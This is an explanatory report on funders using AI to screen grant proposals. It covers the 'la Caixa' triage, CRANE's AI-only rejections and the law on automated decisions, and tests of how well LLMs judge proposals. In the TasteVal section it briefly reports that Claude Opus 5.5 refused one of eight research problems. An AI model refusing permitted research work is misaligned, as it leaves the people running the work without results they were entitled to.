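The foundation could get an answer sooner by sending a random 20 of the removed proposals to reviewers and seeing whether any reach an interview. About 14% of the reviewed proposals did in 2025, so if the removed proposals were just as good, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the 20 would. The test would add about 60 reviews, or 3% of the total. It would be enough to show whether the removed proposals are worse than average, but not whether a few of them are excellent. The foundation could also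 repeat the 2022 trial every few years, suspending the removals for one round.

All these tests use peer review as the standard for a correct decision, so a proposal that the models and the reviewers both rated too low would count as a correct rejection.

### Bias learned from past scores

Before the trial, the team checked whether past reviewers had favoured applicants by characteristics such as gender or geography, and found no systematic bias. Readers at the workshop were still worried, because the scores came from a limited group of people who reviewed year after year, and a model might pick up that group's prejudices even without seeing names. For example, writing style can reflect an applicant's first language, and everyone has to apply in English. The foundation was already trying to diversify its reviewers.

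Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest checking whether women lead a larger share of the flagged proposals than of all proposals. The foundation's results don't break down the flags by gender, but they allow a comparison of removals. In 2025 and 2026 together, the screening stage removed 11.5% of the proposals led by women (77 of 667) and 9.0% of those led by men (75 of 837), counting the one withdrawal. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

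The gap is wider at the next stage, where people do the scoring. Of the proposals that went to peer review in those two rounds, 10.8% of those led by women reached an interview, compared with 15.2% of those led by men. A gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The men may have worked in different fields or had more experience, so the gap doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased. But the models are supposed to learn from the latest scores every year, so the team should repeat its original bias check on the newer data.

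Bias against unusual ideas may be harder to avoid. The competition's rules encourage "unconventional approaches to health problems", while the models flag proposals that resemble past low scorers. The team warned the readers that the models might flag a good proposal for being too innovative, and told them it was their job to notice. The readers replied that their written instructions should emphasize this much more. Both of the winners that the readers dismissed in the trial were unusual.

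### Appeals and penalties

The foundation has told applicants about the AI step from the start. Slides from an information session, the "la Caixa" Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call 2023*, introduced it as a new process and warned that there would be no appeals. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 described the models and the two readers, linked to the team's paper, and also ruled out appeals. Rejected applicants got an email, and only those who passed the screening could expect a report on their proposal.

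Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said their main concern was that applicants can't appeal. They argued that applicants should be able to contest the result because the readers make only a superficial assessment and have an incentive to agree with the software. The foundation doesn't allow appeals against peer review either, but by then at least three experts have assessed the whole proposal.

The "la Caixa" Foundation has long barred people from leading a proposal if they scored below 5.50 in the previous round's peer review. Until recently, it exempted those whose proposals the screening had removed. The foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) ended that exemption. The leader of a removed proposal and the principal investigators at its partner institutions now can't lead a proposal in the following round. The foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps this rule and raises the peer-review cutoff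 for leading a proposal in the round after it from 5.50 to 6.00.

The new rule is consistent in one way: a weak proposal now has the same consequence whether the screening or the reviewers catch it. But the screening has thinner evidence, because it relies on two quick readings by people who know that software has already flagged the proposal. An applicant removed by mistake used to miss one round and now misses two. The foundation also loses an easy source of evidence about mistakes, since it can no longer see how rejected leaders do when they apply again the next year.

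## The UK cybersecurity call in which AI rejected half the applications

The "la Caixa" Foundation's software can't reject a proposal until two people have read it. In 2026 CRANE, a British research network, used AI to reject half the applications to a small grant competition before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected. On 5 October, ten days after that article, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would redo the whole review.

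Oxford University's computer science department leads the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE), with £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. EPSRC is part of UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. CRANE's mailing list had 639 recipients, according to its annual report (CRANE, 2026), so applicants, reviewers and organisers all came from a fairly small community.

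### What CRANE told applicants

In its call document of 15 June, CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to nine months. Grants were capped at £50,000, with a suggested minimum of £10,000, so the money would pay for between 11 and 58 projects. Only CRANE members could apply, and each could lead only one proposal. Applicants had to register by 13 July and submit a proposal of up to 4,000 words (1,500 for the smallest grants), a budget and a letter of agreement from their employer by 31 July. CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September, which left six weeks, mostly in August, for the review.

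Most of the document describes an ordinary peer review. CRANE would recruit reviewers from its members, and they and the panel members would assess applications against seven criteria, including novelty, importance and value for money. A panel of CRANE's leaders and advisers would then rank the applications and identify any that were not fundable. A separate paragraph warned that CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", but added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the panel would make the final ranking decisions. In briefing slides the same month, CRANE (2026) said it might use AI in its evaluation "subject to institutional limitations".

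Applicants therefore knew that AI might play some part. But the document didn't state that software could reject a proposal by itself, and most people would have taken "initial assessment" to mean a score or summary for the reviewers to use. The panel still made the final ranking, so CRANE could argue that it kept its word, but that defence is weak because the panel could rank only the half of the applications that reached it. The panel was also supposed to decide which applications were unfundable, yet it never saw the ones the software rejected. No reviewer could be accountable for those applications, because nobody had reviewed them.

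One of the call's three themes was decision-making by people and AI together. CRANE invited research on how to "avoid automation bias and maintain meaningful human control", so some applicants were presumably experts on these subjects.

### Confidentiality and delegation

Giving a proposal to an AI tool may expose confidential ideas. This matters more in cybersecurity, where a proposal may describe an unfixed weakness in a real system. CRANE promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers, and said that any use of AI would respect its duty of confidentiality.

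Whether an AI tool is compatible with such a promise depends on where it runs and what happens to the text afterwards. If the model runs on the university's own computers, nobody new receives the text. A commercial service adds another company that applicants have to trust, even if its contract forbids it to keep the text or train on it. A public chatbot may not offer even that contractual protection. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which UKRI and six other British bodies revised in June 2026, allows them to process applications with generative AI tools that have passed a security assessment, but not with public versions.

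Even if the software is secure, funders still have to decide whether a machine should judge proposals at all. In the same statement, the funders commit to not using generative AI to make funding decisions. The rules for individual assessors are stricter. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* allows them to use it to polish the language of a review, but not to understand, summarise or evaluate an application. In *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), the European Research Council (ERC) forbids reviewers to ask for a summary or an assessment even from a model on their own computer, because forming a judgement is their job.

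It is less clear how far UKRI's rules applied to CRANE. They cover UKRI's own competitions, whereas CRANE holds a UKRI grant and passes some of it on. CRANE promised applicants only that its process would be "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice". EPSRC reviewers are not allowed to use generative tools to assess applications, so if CRANE's tool was generative, using it to reject half the applications is hard to reconcile even with that promise. UKRI could make the position clear by including its rules in the terms of any grant whose holder runs competitions.

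### What UKRI's own reforms allow

UKRI had announced eight changes to its own grant assessment in the same month as the row. They start in October 2026 and should help it cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, writes that UKRI is under pressure as applications have increased and success rates have fallen, partly because AI makes applications easier to write and partly because money is tight. The science minister, Chris McDonald, has called funding competitions a "value-destroying activity".

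Only one of the eight measures uses AI in assessment. UKRI will explore "AI-assisted assessment", beginning with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions that people made. Another measure tests triage by UKRI's staff. The reforms therefore don't permit AI to reject a live application, though they don't permanently rule it out. UKRI didn't specify in its announcement how accurate AI would have to be before a live trial.

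UKRI had already funded similar research. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a 12-month project that is using past applications, both funded and unfunded, to test AI in four roles: triaging weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the opinions of several reviewers, and scoring a single criterion such as originality.

Several of the remaining measures reduce the work of review without AI. UKRI will limit applications to some popular calls, although Salmon points out that this can move the work to universities, which then have to choose between their own researchers and may be worse at it. UKRI will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reported that a UKRI pilot of this method cut the time from deadline to decision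 by 53–65%.

Distributed review would have suited CRANE because the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If every applicant reviews five proposals, every proposal gets five reviews, however many people apply. CRANE already planned to recruit reviewers from its members and to let them apply too. Applicants have a motive to mark down their rivals, but a funder can reduce it by splitting applicants into groups that compete separately and having each group review another group's proposals.

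### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automatic score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a funder probably can't avoid the rule by having an official sign off a list of rejections that nobody has checked.

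The UK kept this rule when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by machine, provided they give people information about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information, which an applicant might mention to explain a career break.

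Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". CRANE's rejections probably fit that description if nobody read the proposals. Somebody must have chosen the tool and decided how to use it, but those choices concerned the whole competition rather than any one applicant. The proposals also contained personal data, since CRANE asked for the researchers' track records.

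It is harder to say whether a grant rejection is significant. The Act doesn't mention research grants. A rejection takes away no legal right, the money would have gone to the applicant's employer, and £50,000 is small for a research grant. But European regulators' guidelines treat the loss of a job opportunity or a university place as potentially significant, and CRANE allowed early-career researchers to request their own salaries. Being turned down was much like failing to get a job for someone whose next contract depended on the grant, though probably not for a professor who wanted £10,000 for a feasibility study. A funder can't easily sort its applicants this way, so it is prudent to offer the safeguards to everyone.

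If the law did apply, using AI alone was not necessarily illegal, but CRANE would have needed those safeguards. Its call document mentioned AI but did not say how applicants could contest a rejection or ask for a person to read their application. By promising to reassess every application, CRANE offered all applicants the human intervention that the Act would have let them request.

### How many good proposals a cut of half removes

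The "la Caixa" Foundation removed about 11% of its applications in 2025, while CRANE's tool removed half. The difference matters a great deal when the tool is weak. Suppose again that quality and scores both follow bell curves and correlate at $\rho$. A proposal whose quality is $q$ standard deviations above the mean falls below the cutoff score $t$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t-\rho q}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

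where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$. The cutoff $t$ is 0 for a cut of half and −1.23 for a cut of 11%. Averaging over the best 20% of proposals gives the share of them that the tool would wrongly remove.

| Correlation between score and quality | Best proposals lost in a cut of 11% | Best proposals lost in a cut of half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 11% | 50% |
| 0.26 | 5% | 35% |
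| 0.5 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 0.8 | under 0.1% | 5% |

The 0.26 correlation comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026), which compared scores from the best of six LLMs with reviewers' average scores. Yusuf judged it too weak for the final panel stage but perhaps useful for identifying the weakest proposals. A screen that weak does little harm if it removes only the bottom tenth of proposals, but it loses about a third of the best ones if it removes half. CRANE's tool may have been better, but even at a correlation of 0.5, rejecting half the applications would have removed more than a fifth of the best proposals.

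Rejecting a random half would do even worse. A funder that couldn't read more than half its applications would therefore be better off with a weak AI screen than with a coin toss, at least on average quality. But a competition of this size probably doesn't have to make that choice.

### Small grants and the claim to a human reading

There is a good case that small grants don't justify full peer review. Pollitt and colleagues surveyed two UK research councils and found that reviewers' time cost about £1,700 per application, or £7,400 per award once unsuccessful applications are included. That is less than 1% of a typical award in their sample, but with the same costs and success rate it would be 15% of a £50,000 grant and 74% of a £10,000 one. CRANE's proposals were short and should have been cheaper to review, but a funder giving out £10,000 at a time still needs a lighter process.

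A lighter process can still include a human reader. An experienced researcher could probably read one of these proposals and write a brief verdict in half an hour. At an assumed £60 an hour, reading 100 rejected proposals once would cost £3,000, or about 0.5% of CRANE's £580,000, and reading them twice would cost about 1%. Skipping these readings seems to save too little to justify rejection by AI alone.

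Having a person read each application would also be fairer to applicants. They spent far more than half an hour on their proposals, and CRANE had led them to expect reviewers. Quick readings miss things too, so accuracy can't be the only reason for them. In the "la Caixa" trial, the readers agreed to remove a flagged proposal that later won a grant. But a reader can explain the decision to the applicant and answer for it.

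A partial lottery also turns people down without giving a reason related to their work, but every proposal in the draw has the same chance. A model may reject a certain kind of research every time, and if other funders adopt similar models, they could all wrongly reject the same applicant.

CRANE could easily have warned researchers that software might reject a proposal before anyone read it, and let them decide whether to apply on those terms. Explaining a rejection is harder. An LLM can produce a fluent explanation for any rejection, and the explanation may have little to do with how the model arrived at its score. Reasons are most useful when applicants can check them. For example, CRANE excluded student costs and projects beyond an early stage of technical development. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects under one of these rules can point to the paragraph that proves the mistake,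 but can't rebut a low score for novelty that way. It would make sense to let software propose rejections on formal grounds and leave judgements of merit to people.

An appeal could then be a request for a person to read the application. If all 100 rejected applicants in the example above appealed, the readings would cost the same £3,000.

### The reassessment as a test of the AI

CRANE's decision to start again could produce unusually good evidence about the AI tool, because people would judge the applications it had rejected. If the tool was no better than chance, about half the winners should come from the rejected half. The small number of awards limits the strength of this evidence. With 11 winners, chance alone would put two or fewer in the rejected half about 3% of the time, and three or fewer about 11% of the time. CRANE could learn more by comparing the AI's results with reviewers'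 scores for every application, including the unsuccessful ones.

For a fair comparison, the new reviewers shouldn't know which applications the AI rejected. That may be difficult to arrange in a small field after a public row. CRANE would also need a second group of people to score at least a sample of the applications, because reviewers disagree so often that some of the AI's apparent mistakes would only reflect differences between one group of reviewers and another.

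In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the competition as closed and showed no awards or reassessment results. CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December and to end by June 2027. Unless it moves the end date, a project delayed until January will have at most six months instead of nine.

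## Tests of whether language models can judge research proposals

UKRI plans to try AI on past applications before going further. Other researchers have already run similar tests, six of which appeared in 2026. In one, the best LLM did only slightly better than chance, while in another, the best LLM beat the experts. Much of the difference comes from what each test counted as a right answer.

### Agreement with UK reviewers

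The largest of the six, which supplied the 0.26 correlation for the CRANE estimates, covers 2,267 applications to four open funding calls from 2023, two run by the ESRC and two by the EPSRC. UKRI let Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues read the applications only inside a secure computing system with no internet connection. That ruled out commercial chatbots, so the team used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, which both write out their reasoning before they answer.

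Each model read part of an application along with the councils' published assessment criteria, then gave it a score. The team wrote a short and a long set of instructions, combined each with five wordings of the request, and averaged the ten scores that resulted. (The two reasoning models ran slowly, so they got only the long instructions.)

The scores themselves were little use because they were all so similar. In one EPSRC call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.4 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, while the largest Gemma model's averaged 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The team therefore used rank correlations, which measure how closely two judges order the same proposals. The largest Gemma did best, with these results averaged over the four calls:

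| Experts | Gemma with the experts' average | Gemma with one expert | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma agreed with individual reviewers less than they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.19 compared to 0.24. The 0.26 in the first row is higher because it measures Gemma's agreement with the reviewers' average, which is easier to match than a single reviewer's score. By the averaging formula, one human reviewer would correlate with the average of three others at about 0.34.

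Thelwall and colleagues also estimated that using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would match the experts' average 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call. A human reviewer's choice would match the average of three colleagues about 61% of the time. Both rates are poor, and the gap between them is small.

The correlations also allow a rough estimate of how much closer Gemma would bring a group of reviewers to the consensus if every judge had equal weight.

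| Judges | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 0.38 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and Gemma | 0.72 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

Gemma, a large language model (LLM), is about half as useful as one human reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM might replace one reviewer in the first round, which would slightly reduce accuracy. Adding it to the existing reviewers would slightly improve accuracy and cost almost nothing.

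Gemma did much worse against the panel, but that comparison is unfair. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement with one another must come from having read the same reviews, which Gemma was not given.

Other features of the study probably made the models perform worse too. UKRI supplied only two sections of each application, the vision and the approach, but the models were instructed to consider the team, the costs and the ethics as well. The models also had no examples of past scores to learn from. Gemma 3 dates from early 2025, so it is far behind the best models of late 2026.

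A stronger model might match the reviewers better, though there is little evidence of this in the study. The smallest Gemma was clearly the worst of its family, but the two reasoning models did consistently worse than the largest Gemma. The kind of application may matter more than the strength of the model. Thelwall and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Ding and colleagues on proposals to a single physics facility, where correlations with expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool.

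The more serious limit is that nobody knows which of these proposals would have produced good research. The team had no record of later results, and UKRI's system couldn't supply the panels' final scores. If Gemma had ranked highly an excellent proposal that every reviewer underrated, its correlation with the reviewers' scores would have fallen. The correlation also describes the whole ranking, while a funder using a model for triage needs to know how often it puts a good proposal near the bottom.

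### Planted faults

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) added faults to real grant proposals so that they would know what a review should find. They devised 42 faults of six types, inserted them one at a time into six EPSRC applications from one computer science department, and checked whether an LLM's review complained about the fault or its obvious consequences.

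The team had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, review applications in three ways: all at once, one group of sections at a time, and as a "council" of five characters, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, who ranked one another's reviews before a chair combined them. Three other LLMs judged whether each review had caught the fault, and their majority verdicts largely agreed with a person's marking of a sample.

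Counting a partial detection as half, the reviews caught 21% of the faults overall. Reviewing section by section caught 29%. The council caught 17%, no better than a single reading, though it cost much more to run.

| Type of fault | Example | Whole application at once | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | Changed aims in the funder's call | 36% | 53% |
| Funding | Inflated or unjustified costs | 27% | 39% |
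| Timeline | Too much work in too little time | 21% | 27% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 5% | 32% |
| Team | Missing key staff | 9% | 13% |
| Clarity | Unexplained abbreviations, vague methods | 1% | 15% |

The top row overstates how well the model can judge an application, because Thorne and colleagues planted those faults in the funder's call document and left the application unchanged. They suspect that the model's training data included many such documents, which made an unusual one easier to detect.

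The model did worst at spotting unclear writing, a common complaint of human reviewers, and never objected to the altered abbreviations. Thorne and colleagues think this is because LLMs are good at working out what an unclear passage probably means, so they infer the meaning without objecting. That is helpful in a chatbot, but a reviewer is supposed to notice that the applicant left something out. The low score for missing staff may have a similar cause, since nothing in the text shows that a person was removed.

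It's hard to say how bad 21% is, because no human reviewers took the same test. Some of the faults were subtle, and a busy professor might miss most of them too. The rate also isn't adjusted for complaints the model would have made about the undamaged version. Still, the test shows that a fluent review from this model is weak evidence that the proposal is sound.

The scores were also unstable. When the model reviewed the whole application at once, only 14% of the variation in its scores came from real differences between the versions, and the rest was noise between runs. When it reviewed the application section by section, the figure was 50%. For different human reviewers in Norway it was 18–29%, although they were judging a normal range of applications, which is easier to tell apart than six proposals and their damaged copies. A funder that relied on a single run of such a model would add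 more chance to its decisions.

The team also compared the models' comments with those of real reviewers on two of the proposals. Most of the models' points were valid and few contradicted the experts, but many concerned compliance, such as data protection and environmental sustainability, whereas the experts tended just to confirm that the ethics were adequate. When the model worked section by section, it made negative points 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the experts. Such comments may help an applicant who wants a list of things to fix, but a panel needs to know which problems are serious enough to make the project fail.

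### The Swedish fellowships and inherited bias

Rejected applications are usually confidential, but Swedish law gives the public a right of access to official documents. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, used that right to obtain 142 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 competition. They scanned the printouts, translated those written in Swedish into English and removed personal details. Then they asked several open-weight models to score each proposal five times on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence.

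The largest Gemma again did best. Given only each proposal's title and summary, it produced scores that correlated with the experts' average at 0.33. For 26 of the proposals, two expert panels had given separate scores, and those correlated at 0.62. With so few proposals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, but the panels probably agreed with each other a good deal more than with the model.

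Giving the models the full proposal didn't help. Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24, and neither version was clearly better across all the models. If a model were checking whether the methods could answer the question, the pages describing them should have helped. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are guesses based on patterns in the text. The models' scores also agreed more with one another (0.34) than with the experts' scores (0.22), so the models seem to have used some of the same patterns. This fits the results for the damaged proposals, where the model missed most of the detail.

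In 1997 Wennerås and Wold analysed this competition in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, published in *Nature*. They compared the reviewers' scores with the applicants' publication records and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same score. Applicants with ties to a committee member also scored higher than their records explained. The expert scores that Sandström and Thelwall had to treat as the right answers therefore contained sexism and favouritism.

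A model scores higher on an agreement test if it copies such a bias. Suppose half the applicants are women, they are as good as the men, and reviewers score everyone perfectly except for marking every woman down by half a standard deviation. If the funder pays for the top 20%, 27% of the men and 13% of the women win grants. A model that reproduces the reviewers' scores exactly has a correlation of 1 with them, while a perfectly fair model, which would fund 20% of each group, has a correlation of 0.97. The biased model ranks first, and the small gap between the correlations gives no hint that it cuts women's chances by a third.

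A model can pick up reviewers' bias in two ways. A funder may train it on past scores, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does, and removing the names doesn't fully prevent this. Or a funder may try several models and prompts and keep whichever agrees best with past reviewers. This is a mild form of training and can favour a biased model even if no model learned from the scores directly.

The models in the Swedish test weren't trained on the council's scores and saw no names, so they had little chance to favour the committee's friends. Where they disagreed with the experts, they may sometimes have been fairer. But they could have picked up other biases from their training text, and Sandström and Thelwall didn't check whether they favoured men. The data would allow someone to repeat Wennerås and Wold's analysis with the models' scores in place of the reviewers', to see whether women still needed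 better publication records than men. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the panels apparently also considered the host laboratory, which a publication count doesn't capture. But a funder would learn more about fairness from it than from any correlation with the original scores. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, the web page of the project behind the UK study, lists the effect of LLM scores on equality and diversity among its subjects.

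The makers of commercial language models can influence what the models favour. Thelwall and colleagues warn that this could give people outside research a say in the funding of sensitive topics such as gender identity.

### Stronger models and project plans

Three of the tests used some of the strongest models available in 2026. One of these, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, started with eight real research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too, making 32 plans in total. ChatGPT corrected the typing and grammar mistakes in the human plans so that the mistakes wouldn't reveal who had written them.

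Four senior researchers and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored all 32 from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them.

| Reviewer | Plans by people | Plans by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

All the reviewers agreed about how good the human plans were, but the AI reviewers gave the AI plans about one point more. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average to ChatGPT's plans, which the researchers had rated lowest, so they didn't favour their own maker's models. Their preference for AI plans was strongest on clarity and structure, where nearly all the AI plans got full marks, and weakest on whether the methods suited the goal.

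The AI reviewers also correctly identified every plan as written by a human or an AI, while the researchers were right 72–79% of the time. The gap in scores stayed the same when one model had to give all its scores before guessing who wrote each plan, which suggests that recognising an AI author did not push the score up.

No one carried out the plans, so this doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong, and the plans may really have been clearer. The averages are also rough, because there were only eight projects and the four researchers often disagreed. The result is still a problem for any funder that receives both kinds of proposal, because a one-point advantage out of five could easily outweigh the differences in science the funder is trying to detect. A test that used only human-written applications, such as the Swedish one, could not have found this advantage.

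### Experts' preferences between safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), who worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, created another test of strong models, *TASTE*, to find out whether models could help to direct research on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

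At first the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred one proposal to another, a colleague took the same side only 53% of the time. After the discussions, this rose to 68% for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

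The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were closer to 50%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually land between 40% and 60%, so even the best score is at the edge of what guessing would produce. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, though 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

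Some of the failures look fixable. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal to answer a question, and the models gave too much weight to how directly the proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. By subtraction, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, the models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs. Some models also chose differently when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

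A funder's themed call is a lot like one of these questions, because every applicant is trying to answer it. A model with the same bias would favour the proposal that repeats the call most closely over the one with the better idea.

The human standard has weaknesses too. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the text. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but there is no correct weighting for a model to learn.

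Fable 5's 60% on TASTE is a worse performance than Gemma's similar 57–61% on the UK applications, because TASTE contains only pairs that a confident expert found easy to separate. The UK figure covers all pairs of applications, including those that reviewers thought almost equal.

### Choosing experiments

The most impressive result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Each has a score that a program can calculate, usually in under ten minutes, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

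The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, a second AI writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end AI chip or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The humans and the models all work with the same coding AI, so the results should reflect the choice of experiments and not programming skill.

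Efficiency is measured by the chip time needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, and its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Because there were only eight problems, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to work on, the true ratio could be between 1.15 and 4.4. The trend is clearer than any single result, with the efficiency of the leading models doubling about every three months since December 2025.

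In the transcripts, the best human researchers began by measuring how much a result varies by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and it found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the problems may not have required one.

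To see how much the models depended on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the problems. The researcher knew that a score existed but not how the program calculated it, and got no results back from the program. The efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. They didn't test Opus 5.5 this way, but if its efficiency fell by the same share, it would be about level with the experts, who could see their scores.

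One part of the study comes closer to assessing a proposal. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment, along with the results of earlier ones from the same run, and asked them to predict its score. The models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score would repeat and the minimum set by random variation between identical experiments. Models can therefore judge some research before anyone does it, at least when they have seen the results of several similar experiments.

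### Which test is closest to funding

Funding a project is very different from TasteVal. A researcher in TasteVal who picks a bad experiment finds out within hours and tries something else, so skill is largely a matter of learning from results, whereas a funder chooses once and then waits years. Funded projects also have no agreed score at the end. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they didn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving, which is a large part of a funder's judgment. The figure of 2.3 is therefore not a reason to let a model pick grants.

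Spotting planted faults resembles the checks that staff and reviewers do before judging whether the idea is good. These checks matter, and a model that improved on 21% would be useful for them, but a proposal without faults may still not be worth funding.

TASTE is closer to a real funding decision, since it tests whether a model can tell which of two ideas is better before anyone has tried either. But one model wrote all the proposals, all in one young field, and the experts read them quickly. Real funding decisions also tend to depend on comparing proposals of similar quality, and TASTE leaves those comparisons out.

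The UK study is the closest match to real funding decisions because it used real applications, the funders' own criteria and nearly the full range of quality that a council receives. For a funder considering an LLM today, the most relevant finding is probably that a mid-sized model is worth about half a reviewer, though nobody has run the same test on the strongest models. UKRI could run that test without sending any applications outside its secure system if a supplier installed its model there.

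Funders could also change the task to suit a model by giving many small grants for first experiments, then larger ones to the projects that worked. This would produce quick results for the model to learn from and make the task more like TasteVal, but it would work only in fields where a few months of research can produce informative results.

None of these tests compares a model's scores for real grant proposals with what the research went on to achieve. The obvious way to do this is to score applications from ten or twenty years ago and look up the results. But a modern LLM's training data may include those results, so the model could appear to predict a success when it was actually reproducing information from its training. Sandström and Thelwall considered a version of this problem for their 1994 applications and thought it unlikely, since LLMs seem to contain little information about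 individual academic documents. The problem would be harder to rule out for research that led to a famous discovery.

A cleaner method is for funders to have several models score new applications now, hide the scores from everyone who makes the decisions, and compare them with how the research turned out in five or ten years. The models will be out of date by then, but the comparison would show whether models that agree more with reviewers also pick better research, which every agreement test assumes.

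## Forecasting which fields and findings will matter

Forecasts are easier to check than reviewers' scores, because anyone can later count how many papers a field produced or how often other researchers cited a finding. Few forecasters do check. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked at companies and public programmes that publish lists of emerging topics and found none that had reported how its past lists turned out. (Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, a French company that sells such lists.)

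Academics and government agencies have done a little better. FUSE, a programme of the US intelligence services' research agency, set a threshold of 25% on the critical success index for forecasts of growing fields. The index is the number of correct forecasts divided by the total of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses. Gracia describes 2020 work by Klavans, Boyack and Murdick that passed this threshold in six of nine scientific domains. They also named ten research communities they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score those forecasts later, but Gracia could not find the scores.

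The NIH has looked for early signs of breakthroughs instead. For 21 discoveries linked to major prizes, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied which papers researchers had been citing together beforehand. A distinctive pattern appeared, on average, more than five years before the papers that announced the discovery. A funder would also need to know how often the same pattern appears without a breakthrough following, which a sample of prizewinning discoveries can't show.

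### A dated list and a fixed rule

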